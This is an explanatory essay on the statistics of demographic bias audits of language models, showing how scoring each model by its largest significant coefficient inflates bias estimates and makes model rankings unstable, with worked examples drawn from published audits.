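# Selection effects in model bias scores built from the largest significant coefficient

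## How demographic regressions become a single bias score

A demographic bias audit of an AI model checks whether the model treats people differently because of their race, gender, age or some similar attribute. Researchers run many such audits on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because employers, banks and hospitals have begun to use these models in decisions about people. An audit usually yields dozens of estimated effects, one for each attribute in each task, but readers mostly want to know which model is more biased. A convenient way to answer them is to use the largest statistically significant effect as the score for the whole model.

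Using the largest significant coefficient as the bias score introduces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when an analyst chooses which number to report after seeing all of them. An estimate chosen for its size tends to exceed the true effect, and a ranking of models by such estimates can change when somebody repeats the audit.

### The counterfactual audit

Most of these audits rest on a counterfactual comparison, in which the auditor changes only one demographic detail in a prompt about a person and compares the model's answers. Economists used this method before language models existed, sending employers identical résumés under different names and counting the call-backs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied it to medicine. They gave models short cases of acute pain (a broken femur, a migraine, renal colic)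 under eight patient identities, four races by two sexes, and compared the answers for a White man with those for each of the other seven identities on the same case.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some gaps between the versions would appear even if the model ignored the demographic detail. The size of this background variation is called the noise floor. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a hiring audit, measured changes to the top-five shortlist. For one model, this measure reached 8.2% when the demographic cues changed, compared with 2.9% between ordinary reruns. Without the rerun figure, a reader would attribute the whole 8.2% to demographics.

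### Coefficients and the reference group

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models from 12 developer groups to rate loan, job and rental applications. The loan prompt gives the model the role of a credit evaluator at a bank and describes an applicant for a $10,000 loan who has a full-time job, an income of $50,000, a credit score of 680 and $5,000 in savings. One sentence identifies the applicant as young or old, White or Black, a man or a woman, a citizen of a Western or a non-Western country, and with or without an undergraduate degree. The model returns a rating from 0 ("definitely reject") to 100 ("definitely approve"). Five attributes with two values each make 2⁵ = 32 profiles. Each model rated every profile ten times, which gives 320 ratings per model for each type of application and 17,280 ratings in total.

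A regression turns the ratings into effects. For one model in one setting it has the form

rating = a + b₁·woman + b₂·Black + b₃·old + b₄·non-Western + b₅·degree + error

Each named variable is a dummy variable that equals 1 if the applicant has the attribute and 0 if not. The reference group, with zeros throughout, is young White men with Western citizenship and no degree. The term a is their predicted rating. The coefficient b₂ is the estimated change in the rating when the applicant is Black instead of White and the rest of the profile is unchanged. Since the design contains every combination equally often, b₂ is the average of the 160 ratings of Black profiles minus the average of the 160 ratings of White ones. Averaged over the 18 models, this difference favoured Black applicants by 0.94 points in credit, 1.14 in hiring and 1.62 in rental housing. Women and degree holders also received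 higher average ratings in all three settings.

Changing the reference group only flips the sign of a coefficient when an attribute has two values, but with three or more it also changes the sizes of the coefficients. *Technical Report* (2026), a reanalysis of the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and reoffending, tried all 24 possible combinations of reference categories for sex, race and age, and kept the one with the largest number of significant coefficients (eight). Its reference race is African-American, and the coefficients (in log odds, a scale explained below) are −0.40 for Caucasian and −0.64 for Hispanic defendants. If Caucasian defendants had been the reference, the Hispanic coefficient would have been −0.24 with the same data. Anyone who plans to report the largest coefficient should therefore fix the reference group before seeing the results.

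### Standard errors, z-values and p-values

A second run of the same audit would produce slightly different ratings and hence slightly different coefficients. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this random variation in a coefficient. It depends on how widely the ratings scatter and how many there are. Suppose independent ratings scatter around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The difference between two averages of 160 ratings each then has a standard error of 4.5 × √(1/160 + 1/160), or about 0.5 points.

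A coefficient's z-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of getting a z-value at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the true effect were zero. Most of these audits call a coefficient "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-value above 1.96 or below -1.96. Significance is evidence that an effect isn't zero, but it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter. With enough ratings, a gap of a tenth of a point will be significant, while a gap of three points may not be in a small, noisy audit.

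Chupilkin ran the regression separately for each model, using HC3 standard errors, which allow some profiles' ratings to vary more than others'. With five attributes and 18 models, each setting has 90 coefficients. Of these, 49 were significant in credit, 54 in hiring and 51 in rental housing, with no adjustment for the number of tests. If no model had any bias, about 4 or 5 of every 90 would still have been significant, so chance accounts for only a small part of the counts. Most of these models respond to demographics in this experiment. It is harder to express in a single figure how strongly each model responds and to which attributes.

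### Why one audit yields dozens of coefficients

Even this compact design produces 15 coefficients per model, one for each of five attributes in each of three settings. With 32 profiles, the analyst could also estimate interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of attributes, such as an extra penalty for applicants who are both White and without a degree. Including interactions, there would be 31 effects per setting and 93 per model.

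In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) studied Claude 2.0, a model built by their employer, Anthropic. They wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant press credentials, in which "yes" is the good outcome for the person concerned. They filled in each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial categories, which produced 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes" and converted it into log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is unbounded and so suits a regression.

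Their reference person was a white man aged 60. They chose white and male because these groups have historically held the advantage, and 60 for statistical convenience. Each attribute's coefficient relative to this man is its "discrimination score". A positive score means that the model favours the group, a negative score means that it disfavours the group, and zero means no discrimination. The same score can change the probability of a "yes" by different amounts. A score of +1.0 raises it to 0.73 if the reference man's chance is 0.50, but only to 0.96 if his chance is 0.90. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60.

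The audit by Tamkin and colleagues contains seven discrimination scores: one for age, two for gender and four for race. They also let each effect vary across the 70 decisions, which adds 7 × 70 = 490 estimates. They fitted all of these together in a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that pulls noisy estimates towards the common average. They did not combine the results into one number for the audited model.

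Audits have since become larger. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested economic advice in India with 87 demographic identifiers, including 24 for caste and 30 for region. Comparing every pair of identifiers on the same axis takes 276 comparisons for caste, 435 for region and 852 across all six axes, for each model and each type of advice. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies. Tables of this size are hard to take in, so wanting to summarise them is reasonable.

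### The largest-significant score

Suppose that a model has k coefficients b₁, …, b_k, all on the same scale, with p-values p₁, …, p_k. Its largest-significant score is

S = max { |b_j| : p_j < 0.05 }, and S = 0 if no p_j is below 0.05.

The bias score is the largest absolute value among the significant coefficients, or zero if none are significant.

The rule of scoring a model by its largest significant coefficient is not any particular author's, but it combines two practices that each appear in published audits. Reporting the largest coefficient makes sense because people who worry about discrimination care about the group that fares worst, and an average over all coefficients can hide a severe penalty for one group among nineteen harmless ones. Requiring significance seems to guard against mistaking noise for bias.

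One way to turn many demographic effects into a single bias score is to summarize them by the largest. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) is a clear example. The study used 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, from a dataset that records the demographics of its 1,396 participants. It placed each conversation before a new question, so that the model could infer the user's identity only from how the user wrote and what the user had disclosed. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the models were Llama3 and Qwen3. The analysis considered seven identity variables: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, region of residence and region of birth.

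Kearney and colleagues computed two measures. The bias score is a regression coefficient that covers all questions in one application, for example the average number of dollars by which a model's salary advice to Black users differs from its advice to White users. The sensitivity score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answers to the two groups differ significantly (p < 0.05). A model can have a high sensitivity score and a bias score near zero if it favours a group on some questions and disfavours it on others. The paper describes the salary gaps as relatively small, "at its largest being just over $400", but significant. That figure, which is the one readers remember, is the largest of many salary coefficients across two models and seven identity variables. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* similarly reports that one model's effects on CV scores peak at 0.37 points.

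News coverage can omit the statistics altogether. The only dollar gap in TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) is $120,000 a year, and it comes from a single pair of answers in which OpenAI's o3 model advised a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man to ask for $400,000. Unlike Kearney's $400, this gap has no standard error. The study behind the story, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), does not include o3 in its list of models. It repeated each salary question 30 times and found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons.

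A maximum can also appear without any significance test. Nair and colleagues report a "Maximum Observed Gap", the largest percentage difference between any two identifiers on one axis, for each model and type of advice. They compare it with the gap for one pair they named in advance, such as Brahmin and Dalit for caste. The maximum cannot be smaller than the gap for the named pair, and with 276 pairs to choose from, it will usually be larger.

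The other habit is to read a non-significant result as zero. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) uses the coefficient on gender as a language model's bias score and counts a score that misses significance as neutral or unbiased, "as is standard". Kearney and colleagues likewise count a question as unbiased when their regression fails to converge, which happens mostly because the model says "Yes" (or "No") almost regardless of the user. This is easier to defend than zeroing a coefficient that misses significance because the data are noisy, since a model that hardly varies its answers has little room to discriminate. Young and Matthews found no significant difference in opioid decisions in their smaller study, but that study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. They describe the result as no detected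 difference, "not proof of none", whereas a score built from the largest significant coefficient would have recorded it as 0.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports hiring regressions for a range of models and marks significant coefficients with an asterisk. To show what else the rule leaves out, the last column below adds the score it would assign to five of these models, using only the demographic main effects.

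| Model | Black | Female | Over 40 | Largest-significant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.07* | 0.01* | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Falcon H1 | 0.00 | 0.06* | −0.04* | 0.06 |
| GLM 4 | 0.04* | 0.00 | −0.06* | 0.06 |
| Granite 4 | −0.06* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Moonlight | 0.00 | 0.01* | −0.00 | 0.01 |

Falcon H1, GLM 4 and Granite 4 all have a bias score of 0.06. Falcon H1's score comes from a positive coefficient for women, GLM 4's from a negative coefficient for applicants over 40, and Granite 4's from a negative coefficient for Black applicants. An employer choosing between them would want to know which group each score refers to and whether the coefficient is positive or negative.

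The rule also requires coefficients on the same scale. Kearney's salary effects are in dollars and the medical effects are in log odds, so a maximum over both would be meaningless. Even on a shared scale of 0 to 100, comparing coefficients can be misleading when ratings cluster near the top. In Chupilkin's experiment, the average hiring rating was 94.68 and 14% of hiring ratings were exactly 100, which left little room for any group to score higher. The average credit rating was 77.29, and no credit rating reached 100.

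Other papers summarize bias differently. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) gives the percentage of regressions in which each demographic term is significant, and Sorokovikova and colleagues propose their count of significant pairs as a possible measure of bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which covers eleven models, averages the absolute gaps. Counts depend heavily on how much data the auditor collected, and averages dilute a single large gap, so neither is an obvious replacement for the largest significant coefficient if the concern is the worst case.

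### Two invented models

In an invented example, an auditor tests two models, A and B, on five attributes in four tasks. Each model has 20 coefficients, measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Every coefficient has a standard error of 0.5 points, about what 320 ratings per task would give under the scatter assumed earlier. The random errors in the coefficients are independent.

| Model | Largest coefficient (absolute) | SE | z-value | p-value | Largest-significant score |
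|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.009 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.057 | 0 |

With this standard error, a coefficient must exceed 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 points to be significant. Model A's largest coefficient exceeds this threshold and becomes its score. Model B's largest is 0.95 points, so none of its 20 coefficients is significant and it scores 0. No model in this audit could receive a score between 0 and 0.98, whatever its true bias.

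## Why the largest significant coefficient overstates bias

The coefficient estimates in a well-designed audit are unbiased, meaning that each would average out at its true value if the auditor repeated the audit many times. The largest-significant score is biased because the coefficient is chosen for its large estimate, and part of every estimate is random error. Selecting first by significance and then by size favours, at both steps, coefficients whose random errors moved their estimates away from zero.

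### The significance filter

The first step can distort even an audit with a single coefficient. Suppose that the true effect is θ standard errors above zero. Over many repetitions, the z-value follows a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the audit counts the effect only if the z-value lies above c = 1.96 or below −1.96. Let Q(x) be the area under the standard normal curve to the right of x, and φ(x) the height of the curve at x. The probability of a significant result, known as the power of the test, is then

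power = Q(c − θ) + Q(c + θ)

To find the average size of the significant estimates, write the z-value as θ + u, where u is the random error. Errors above any point a contribute φ(a) to the average of u. The upper tail therefore contributes θ·Q(c − θ) + φ(c − θ) to the average absolute z-value. The lower tail, where the sign flips, contributes −θ·Q(c + θ) + φ(c + θ). Adding the two and dividing by the power gives

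average |z| when significant = [θ·(Q(c − θ) − Q(c + θ)) + φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ)] / power

For a true effect of one standard error, the power is 0.1685 + 0.0015 = 0.170 and the numerator is 0.1670 + 0.2516 + 0.0050 = 0.4236. The estimate is therefore significant in 17% of audits, and the significant estimates average 0.4236 / 0.170 = 2.49 standard errors in magnitude. In the invented audit, where the standard error is 0.5 points, significant estimates of a true 0.5-point gap would average 1.25 points in magnitude.

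In the other 83% of audits, this coefficient scores zero. The average score across all audits, including the zeros, is 0.42 standard errors, less than half the true value. So with one coefficient, the rule overstates the bias when the coefficient is significant and misses it otherwise.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) names two ways a significant estimate can mislead. The exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error, is the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which in a bias audit means identifying the wrong group as disadvantaged. The formula above gives both quantities.

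| True effect (SE) | Power | Average size when significant (SE) | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign when significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.39 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.49 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 52% | 2.77 | 1.4 | below 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 3.15 | 1.1 | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 98% | 4.05 | 1.0 | below 0.01% |

The third column hardly changes between the first two rows. A significant estimate from a weak test is roughly 2.4 standard errors in size almost regardless of the true effect, so it depends more on the audit's sample size than on the model. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proved that the exaggeration ratio always falls as power rises, which earlier authors had seen only in simulations. Low power is common even in expensive research. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*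 (2020), a clinical trial with the median power of 13% overstates its effect by a factor of about 2.9 if it reaches significance.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 and a p-value of 0.015. In other research on sex ratios, most such differences are around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, only 6% of surveys this size would produce a significant difference. Those that did would overstate it about eightfold, and 19% would have the sign wrong.

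The calculation requires a true effect taken from outside the data, and critics have mainly questioned its practical use. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that neither quantity helps much in designing or interpreting a study. The article recommends reporting the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that would have been significant) or an estimate adjusted for the bias. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, adds that Gelman now regards the calculations as mainly rhetorical and wouldn't use them in practice, although the 2014 article recommended them both before and after data collection. This is a fair objection to dividing an audit's score by an assumed exaggeration ratio, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of the filter. The critical effect size is a simpler way to show the filter's effect. In the invented audit it is 0.98 points, so every non-zero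 score is at least that large.

### The largest of many estimates

The second step, taking the maximum, would inflate the score even without a significance test. If three coefficients have true values of zero and independent errors, the largest of them averages 0.85 standard errors above zero. Each extra coefficient adds another chance of a large error, which raises the expected maximum. The score is also based on absolute values, so large negative errors inflate it too.

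The table below applies to a model with no bias and independent errors. The first numerical column ignores significance, and the other two apply the full rule.

| Number of coefficients | Expected largest absolute value (SE) | Chance of a non-zero score | Average score when non-zero (SE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 23% | 2.36 |
| 20 | 2.17 | 64% | 2.43 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 99% | 2.75 |

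For an unbiased model, the probability that none of the invented audit's 20 coefficients is significant is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. An unbiased model therefore gets a non-zero score 64% of the time, and those non-zero scores average 2.43 standard errors, or 1.2 points. Model A's score of 1.30 is barely above that average.

The significance filter makes a false score large, while the number of coefficients mostly determines how often one occurs. Going from one coefficient to 20 raises the chance of a non-zero score from 5% to 64%, but adds only 0.09 standard errors to the average size of a non-zero score. At 100 coefficients, nearly every audit produces a non-zero score, and taking the largest coefficient starts to increase its size too.

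This growth is slow. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected maximum of N normal errors with mean zero is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. The proof bounds the exponential of the maximum by the sum of all N exponentials, whose expected values are known. An absolute value is the larger of a coefficient and its negative, so 20 coefficients count as N = 40. The upper bound is then 2.72 standard errors, while the actual expected maximum is 2.17. For 100 coefficients, the bound is 3.26.

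The same thing happens when developers compare models on general ability. The model at the top of a leaderboard probably had some luck with the questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that selection inflated one leading score by 0.9 percentage points, and corrects the score to 78.3%. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this inflation, which comes from the limited number of questions.

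### Correlated coefficients

These figures assume independent errors. Chupilkin's experiment comes close to this within each setting because its design contains every combination of attributes equally often, so the error in the race coefficient does not help predict the error in the gender coefficient. In many audits, however, the errors are correlated. When several racial groups share one reference group, an unusually low average for the reference group raises all of their coefficients together. With equally many ratings per group, any two of these coefficients have a correlation of 0.5.

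A decomposition in *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) shows what correlation does to the maximum. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error can be written as

error of coefficient j = √ρ · (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) · (own part of j)

The shared part of the error moves all coefficients equally, so it can't make one stand out from the others. Only the part specific to each coefficient can, so the expected value of the largest signed coefficient shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The reduction is smaller for absolute values, since a large shared error in either direction can push many coefficients past the threshold at once.

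If the 20 errors in the invented audit had a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, an unbiased model would get a non-zero score 42% of the time instead of 64%. But the average size of those non-zero scores would still be about 2.4 standard errors.

The number of comparisons can overstate how much selection inflates the largest gap. The 276 caste comparisons by Nair and colleagues are all differences between the same 24 averages. If the model treated all 24 castes identically, and the averages had equal and independent errors, the largest gap would be about 2.75 standard errors of a difference. With 276 independent comparisons it would be about 3.1, so most of the inflation remains even though the comparisons share averages.

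### When the inflation is negligible

The inflation matters little if one true effect is much larger than both the noise and the other effects. Suppose one of the 20 coefficients in the invented audit has a real effect and the other 19 are zero.

| True effect (points) | In SE | Chance of a non-zero score | Average score when non-zero (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 82% | 1.35 |
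| 1.5 | 3 | 94% | 1.61 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 99% | 2.02 |

When the true effect is 2 points, the score is about right. When the true effect is 0.5 points, non-zero scores average about two and a half times the true effect and usually belong to the wrong attribute. The real effect reaches significance in only 17% of audits, so at least three quarters of the non-zero scores come from coefficients whose true value is zero. Even with scores of zero included, the average is 0.85 points, which is still too high.

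Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, give an exact formula for the simpler case of choosing the larger of two estimates without a significance test. If the estimates have independent errors, equal standard errors and equal true effects, the larger one exceeds its true effect by 0.56 standard errors on average. When the estimate with the larger true effect is chosen, the average excess is 0.11 standard errors if the true effects are two standard errors apart and 0.005 if they are four apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found the same pattern in simulated decisions between several options. They replaced the numbers in their original article because of a simulation error, but the disappointment with the chosen option still shrank as the true values moved apart.

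More data also helps, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of ratings. With 16 times as many ratings, the standard error in the invented audit would be 0.125 points. A true gap of 0.5 points would then be four standard errors, and the score would overstate it by about 1%. For an unbiased model, the extra ratings would shrink the average false score to 0.3 points, but the chance of getting one would remain 64%.

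A large study of financial analysis shows how selection can matter even when noise doesn't. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by US companies. The models played nine investor roles, such as short seller or risk manager, and returned a score from −1 to +1 that was supposed to reflect only the evidence in the report. Each role's coefficient measures how far it moves the score from a neutral analyst's score for the same report. The regression works the same way for these roles as it does for demographic groups.

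The headline results average the absolute coefficients of four "strongest-signal" roles, each paired with a similar user profile. Asaad and colleagues built five such pairs but left out the momentum trader because its effect was close to zero, so they selected on the size of the estimates. However, they report t-values (practically z-values at this sample size) above 20 for the strong roles in every model. That can hardly be true of one coefficient, which rounds to 0.00, but most of the others are so precise that noise adds almost nothing to the average.

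The choice of roles matters much more. The average effect across the twelve models is 0.20 for the four headline roles. Recalculating it from the full table of coefficients gives 0.16 with the momentum trader added and 0.12 for all nine roles. The four headline roles are also not the four strongest. The credit analyst, which had no matching user profile, has an average effect of 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the long-only investor and 0.07 for the environmentally and socially minded investor, both headline roles. The 0.20 is a good estimate for these four roles, but even with a statistical correction for noise, it would poorly describe how strongly roles in general affect the models.

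### A published effect at half its size

Measuring a published effect again is a better test of inflation. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge requests for financial help from applicants whose names suggested their race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black applicants received 0.09 points more than White applicants (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14), Hispanic applicants 0.06 more and Asian applicants 0.05 more. But when the models ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions below White applicants.

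Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each domain, they combined 12 profiles with each of the 40 names from Lukk's study, making 480 applications. Since every name appeared on every profile, no group had stronger applications than another. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked them in groups of four. Some groups contained one profile under four names, while others mixed profiles of different quality so that no single prompt looked like a bias test. The study took 40,726 requests, including 2,500 that reran Lukk's original materials and 8,256 for follow-up experiments.

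The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned coefficients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The hiring ratings still favoured Black applicants, but by 0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092), about half the published 0.09. The corresponding figures were 0.045 in lending and 0.003 in triage. In the rankings where the four names shared one profile, the models always returned a tie, so these rankings can't be used to measure their preferences. The mixed rankings in hiring, extended with 12,000 more ranked applications, favoured Black applicants by 0.008 positions. They were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's 0.067, but the lending and triage rankings were not.

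To check that the method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a planted gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero. The study is therefore better at ruling out large gaps than at detecting gaps of the size in dispute.

Selection could explain part of the drop from 0.090 to 0.047. Lukk's interval implies a standard error of about 0.023 points, and the Black coefficient is the largest of three that share a reference group. Suppose the true effect in Lukk's audit was 0.047 for all three groups, an assumption that favors this explanation. The largest of the three estimates would then average 0.061, or 0.068 if we count only audits in which it was significant. Selection would account for about half of the drop. The real share is probably smaller, because Lukk reported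 all three coefficients and the non-significant gender effect, so there is little sign of selective reporting.

Chance could explain the rest of the drop, or even all of it. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.023, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.032. The drop of 0.043 is only 1.3 times that, and a difference at least this large would arise about 19% of the time if the true effect were the same in both studies.

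The studies also differ in ways that could change the true effect. The second study's hiring task used résumés instead of appeals for help with the rent, and its models were fewer and different, most of them run with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the hiring effect fell from 0.075 to 0.009, though both intervals were wide. On Lukk's materials, their five models favoured Black applicants by 0.193 points, which is more than the published figure, whereas selection would predict less. But the interval runs from −0.133 to 0.544, so the result is compatible with the published effect, with half of it and with none. Separating selection from the other explanations would take a much larger repeat of Lukk's rating task with the original 14 models.

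## Why rankings of models by this score are unstable

The largest-significant score inflates bias more for some models than for others, which can change their order. The amount of inflation depends on which random errors happen to push coefficients past the significance threshold, how noisy each model's answers are, and how many ratings and coefficients the auditor collected.

### The jump at the threshold

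Only a statistically significant coefficient can determine the score, so a small change in one estimate can change the score a lot. In the invented audit, moving one estimate from 1.95 to 1.97 standard errors, a change of 0.01 points, can move a model's score from 0 to about 0.98.

An unbiased model in the invented audit scores zero 36% of the time. If the audit compares two such models, there is a 46% chance (2 × 0.36 × 0.64) that one scores zero and the other appears to have a gap of about a point or more. Both correctly score zero only 13% of the time. In the remaining 41%, both score above zero, and their order depends on which model had the larger maximum error. The same percentages apply to two audits of one unbiased model.

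Real bias makes it less common for only one of the two models to score zero. If both models have a true gap of 1 point on one coefficient and none on the other 19, this still happens in 30% of audits.

Models A and B score 1.30 and 0, but their largest estimates, 1.30 and 0.95, differ by only 0.35 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, so the difference has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. This gives a z-value of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.62. Taken at face value, the two estimates are no evidence that the models differ.

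Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, described a common error in applied research, which is to conclude that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant. Gelman's earlier blog post *the difference* (2005) has an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The larger effect has a p-value of 1.2% and the smaller one equals its standard error, so they look very different. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so it is not statistically significant.

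Even large differences in p-value can arise by chance, so the problem goes beyond the arbitrariness of any cutoff. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. The corresponding z-values are 2.81 and 1.28. If they come from two identical experiments, the gap between them is 1.53/√2 = 1.1 standard errors, so chance alone could easily produce both results. A stricter threshold would therefore not stabilise the ranking, because it would only move the jump in the score to a different place and make it bigger.

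Suppose the true effects equal the estimates exactly, 1.30 points for A and 0.95 for B, and the other 38 coefficients never affect the scores. Both assumptions favour a stable ranking, but a repeat of the audit would still rank B as more biased than A about 26% of the time and give both models a score of zero 14% of the time.

### A different attribute each time

Two runs of an audit can give a model similar scores even when those scores come from different attributes or tasks. If an unbiased model has 20 coefficients, each is equally likely to be the largest significant one, so two runs that both give a non-zero score will select the same attribute in the same task only 5% of the time.

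Two runs reliably take their scores from the same coefficient only when its true gap is large. If one coefficient has a true gap of 1 point (two standard errors) and the others have none, about half of the non-zero scores come from the real gap. Two runs with non-zero scores then use the same coefficient 27% of the time. With a true gap of 2 points, they do so 91% of the time. Unless the gaps are that large, a ranking often compares different coefficients, such as one model's coefficient for age in hiring and another's for race in lending.

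### Noisier models

The threshold is a fixed number of standard errors, so it is higher in points for a model whose answers vary more. If a third unbiased model has a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 0.5, it gets a non-zero score just as often as the others, but its non-zero scores are at least 1.96 points and average 2.4. When this model and an unbiased model with a standard error of 0.5 both have non-zero scores, the noisier one ranks as more biased more than 99% of the time.

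Noise can also hide bias. A true gap of 1.5 points reaches significance in 85% of audits if the standard error is 0.5, but in only 32% if it is 1.0.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* provides a real example. The study scored 572 CVs from 0 to 100 for job fit, then added a line stating or implying the applicant's gender, ethnicity or region of origin. It compared two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with JEV, a decision model that returns probabilities for fixed answer options without writing text. It also scored the unchanged CVs seven times to measure the noise floor. The last column of the table below applies the largest-significant rule to the study's significance marks, which are already corrected for the number of tests.

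| Model | Typical variation of a CV's score between reruns (SD) | Largest coefficient (absolute) | Significant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.50 | 0.37 | yes | 0.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 0.33 | no | 0 |

JEV, the steadiest of the three models, gets the only non-zero bias score. Luna gets zero largely because its CV scores vary more between reruns. A coefficient for an explicitly stated attribute averages 572 differences between two versions of a CV, so rerun noise alone gives it a standard error of roughly 0.24 points for Luna (4.11 × √(2/572)) and 0.03 for JEV. Luna's coefficients must therefore reach at least 0.48 points to be significant, while JEV's can be significant from about 0.06. Stating that an applicant is a woman raised Luna's scores by 0.33 points and JEV's by 0.12, but only JEV's effect was significant. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*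 warns that the absence of significant effects in the two language models "does not imply absence of bias".

The noise floor matters even more for shortlists. Between ordinary reruns, 29.6% of the candidates in Luna's average top five dropped out, as did 18.3% of those in Sol's. After the demographic edits, 24.5% to 50.0% dropped out for Luna and 3.7% to 14.8% for Sol. Luna's range includes its noise floor of 29.6%, while Sol's is entirely below its noise floor of 18.3%.

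Rerunning a model doesn't capture every kind of noise. Laya, a second decision model in the study, gives identical answers every time, so its noise floor is zero. But adding a single line to a CV pushed nearly all candidates down by one or two places, including those in the reference groups. Most of that shift can't be a preference between groups, since it affects all of them. For Laya, the relevant comparison is between one added line and another.

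Young and Matthews propose that medical audits report the noise floor together with a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the audit would probably have found. At the usual target of 80% power, this is about 2.8 standard errors for a single coefficient, or 1.4 points in the invented audit. If an audit reported this figure next to a score of 0, readers could see how large a gap it could have missed. Young and Matthews have not yet tested whether reporting these figures changes an audit's conclusions.

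### More ratings or more attributes

The score also depends on how many coefficients an audit estimates for each model. Suppose two models are unbiased, one with 5 coefficients and the other with 20, all with the same standard error. The largest of the 25 errors is four times as likely to belong to the second model, so the second model ranks as more biased in 58% of audits and the first in 14%. In the rest, neither model has a significant coefficient, so they tie at zero.

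Collecting more ratings can raise or lower the score. In the invented audit, a true gap of 0.5 points gives a score of either 0 or at least 0.98. With 16 times as many ratings, the same gap would give a score close to 0.5. Two auditors with different budgets could therefore publish quite different scores for the same model, and rankings on a leaderboard that combined their results would depend partly on those budgets.

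Sample sizes can differ greatly within one study, as they do in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eleven language models and about 500 people per task the same short descriptions of fictional people, with several attributes varied at once. In one task, respondents took the role of a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. The human coefficients are estimated from 4,408 ratings. The researchers planned to collect 409,600 ratings from each model, with 200 answers per scale order (original and reversed) for each of 1,024 descriptions.

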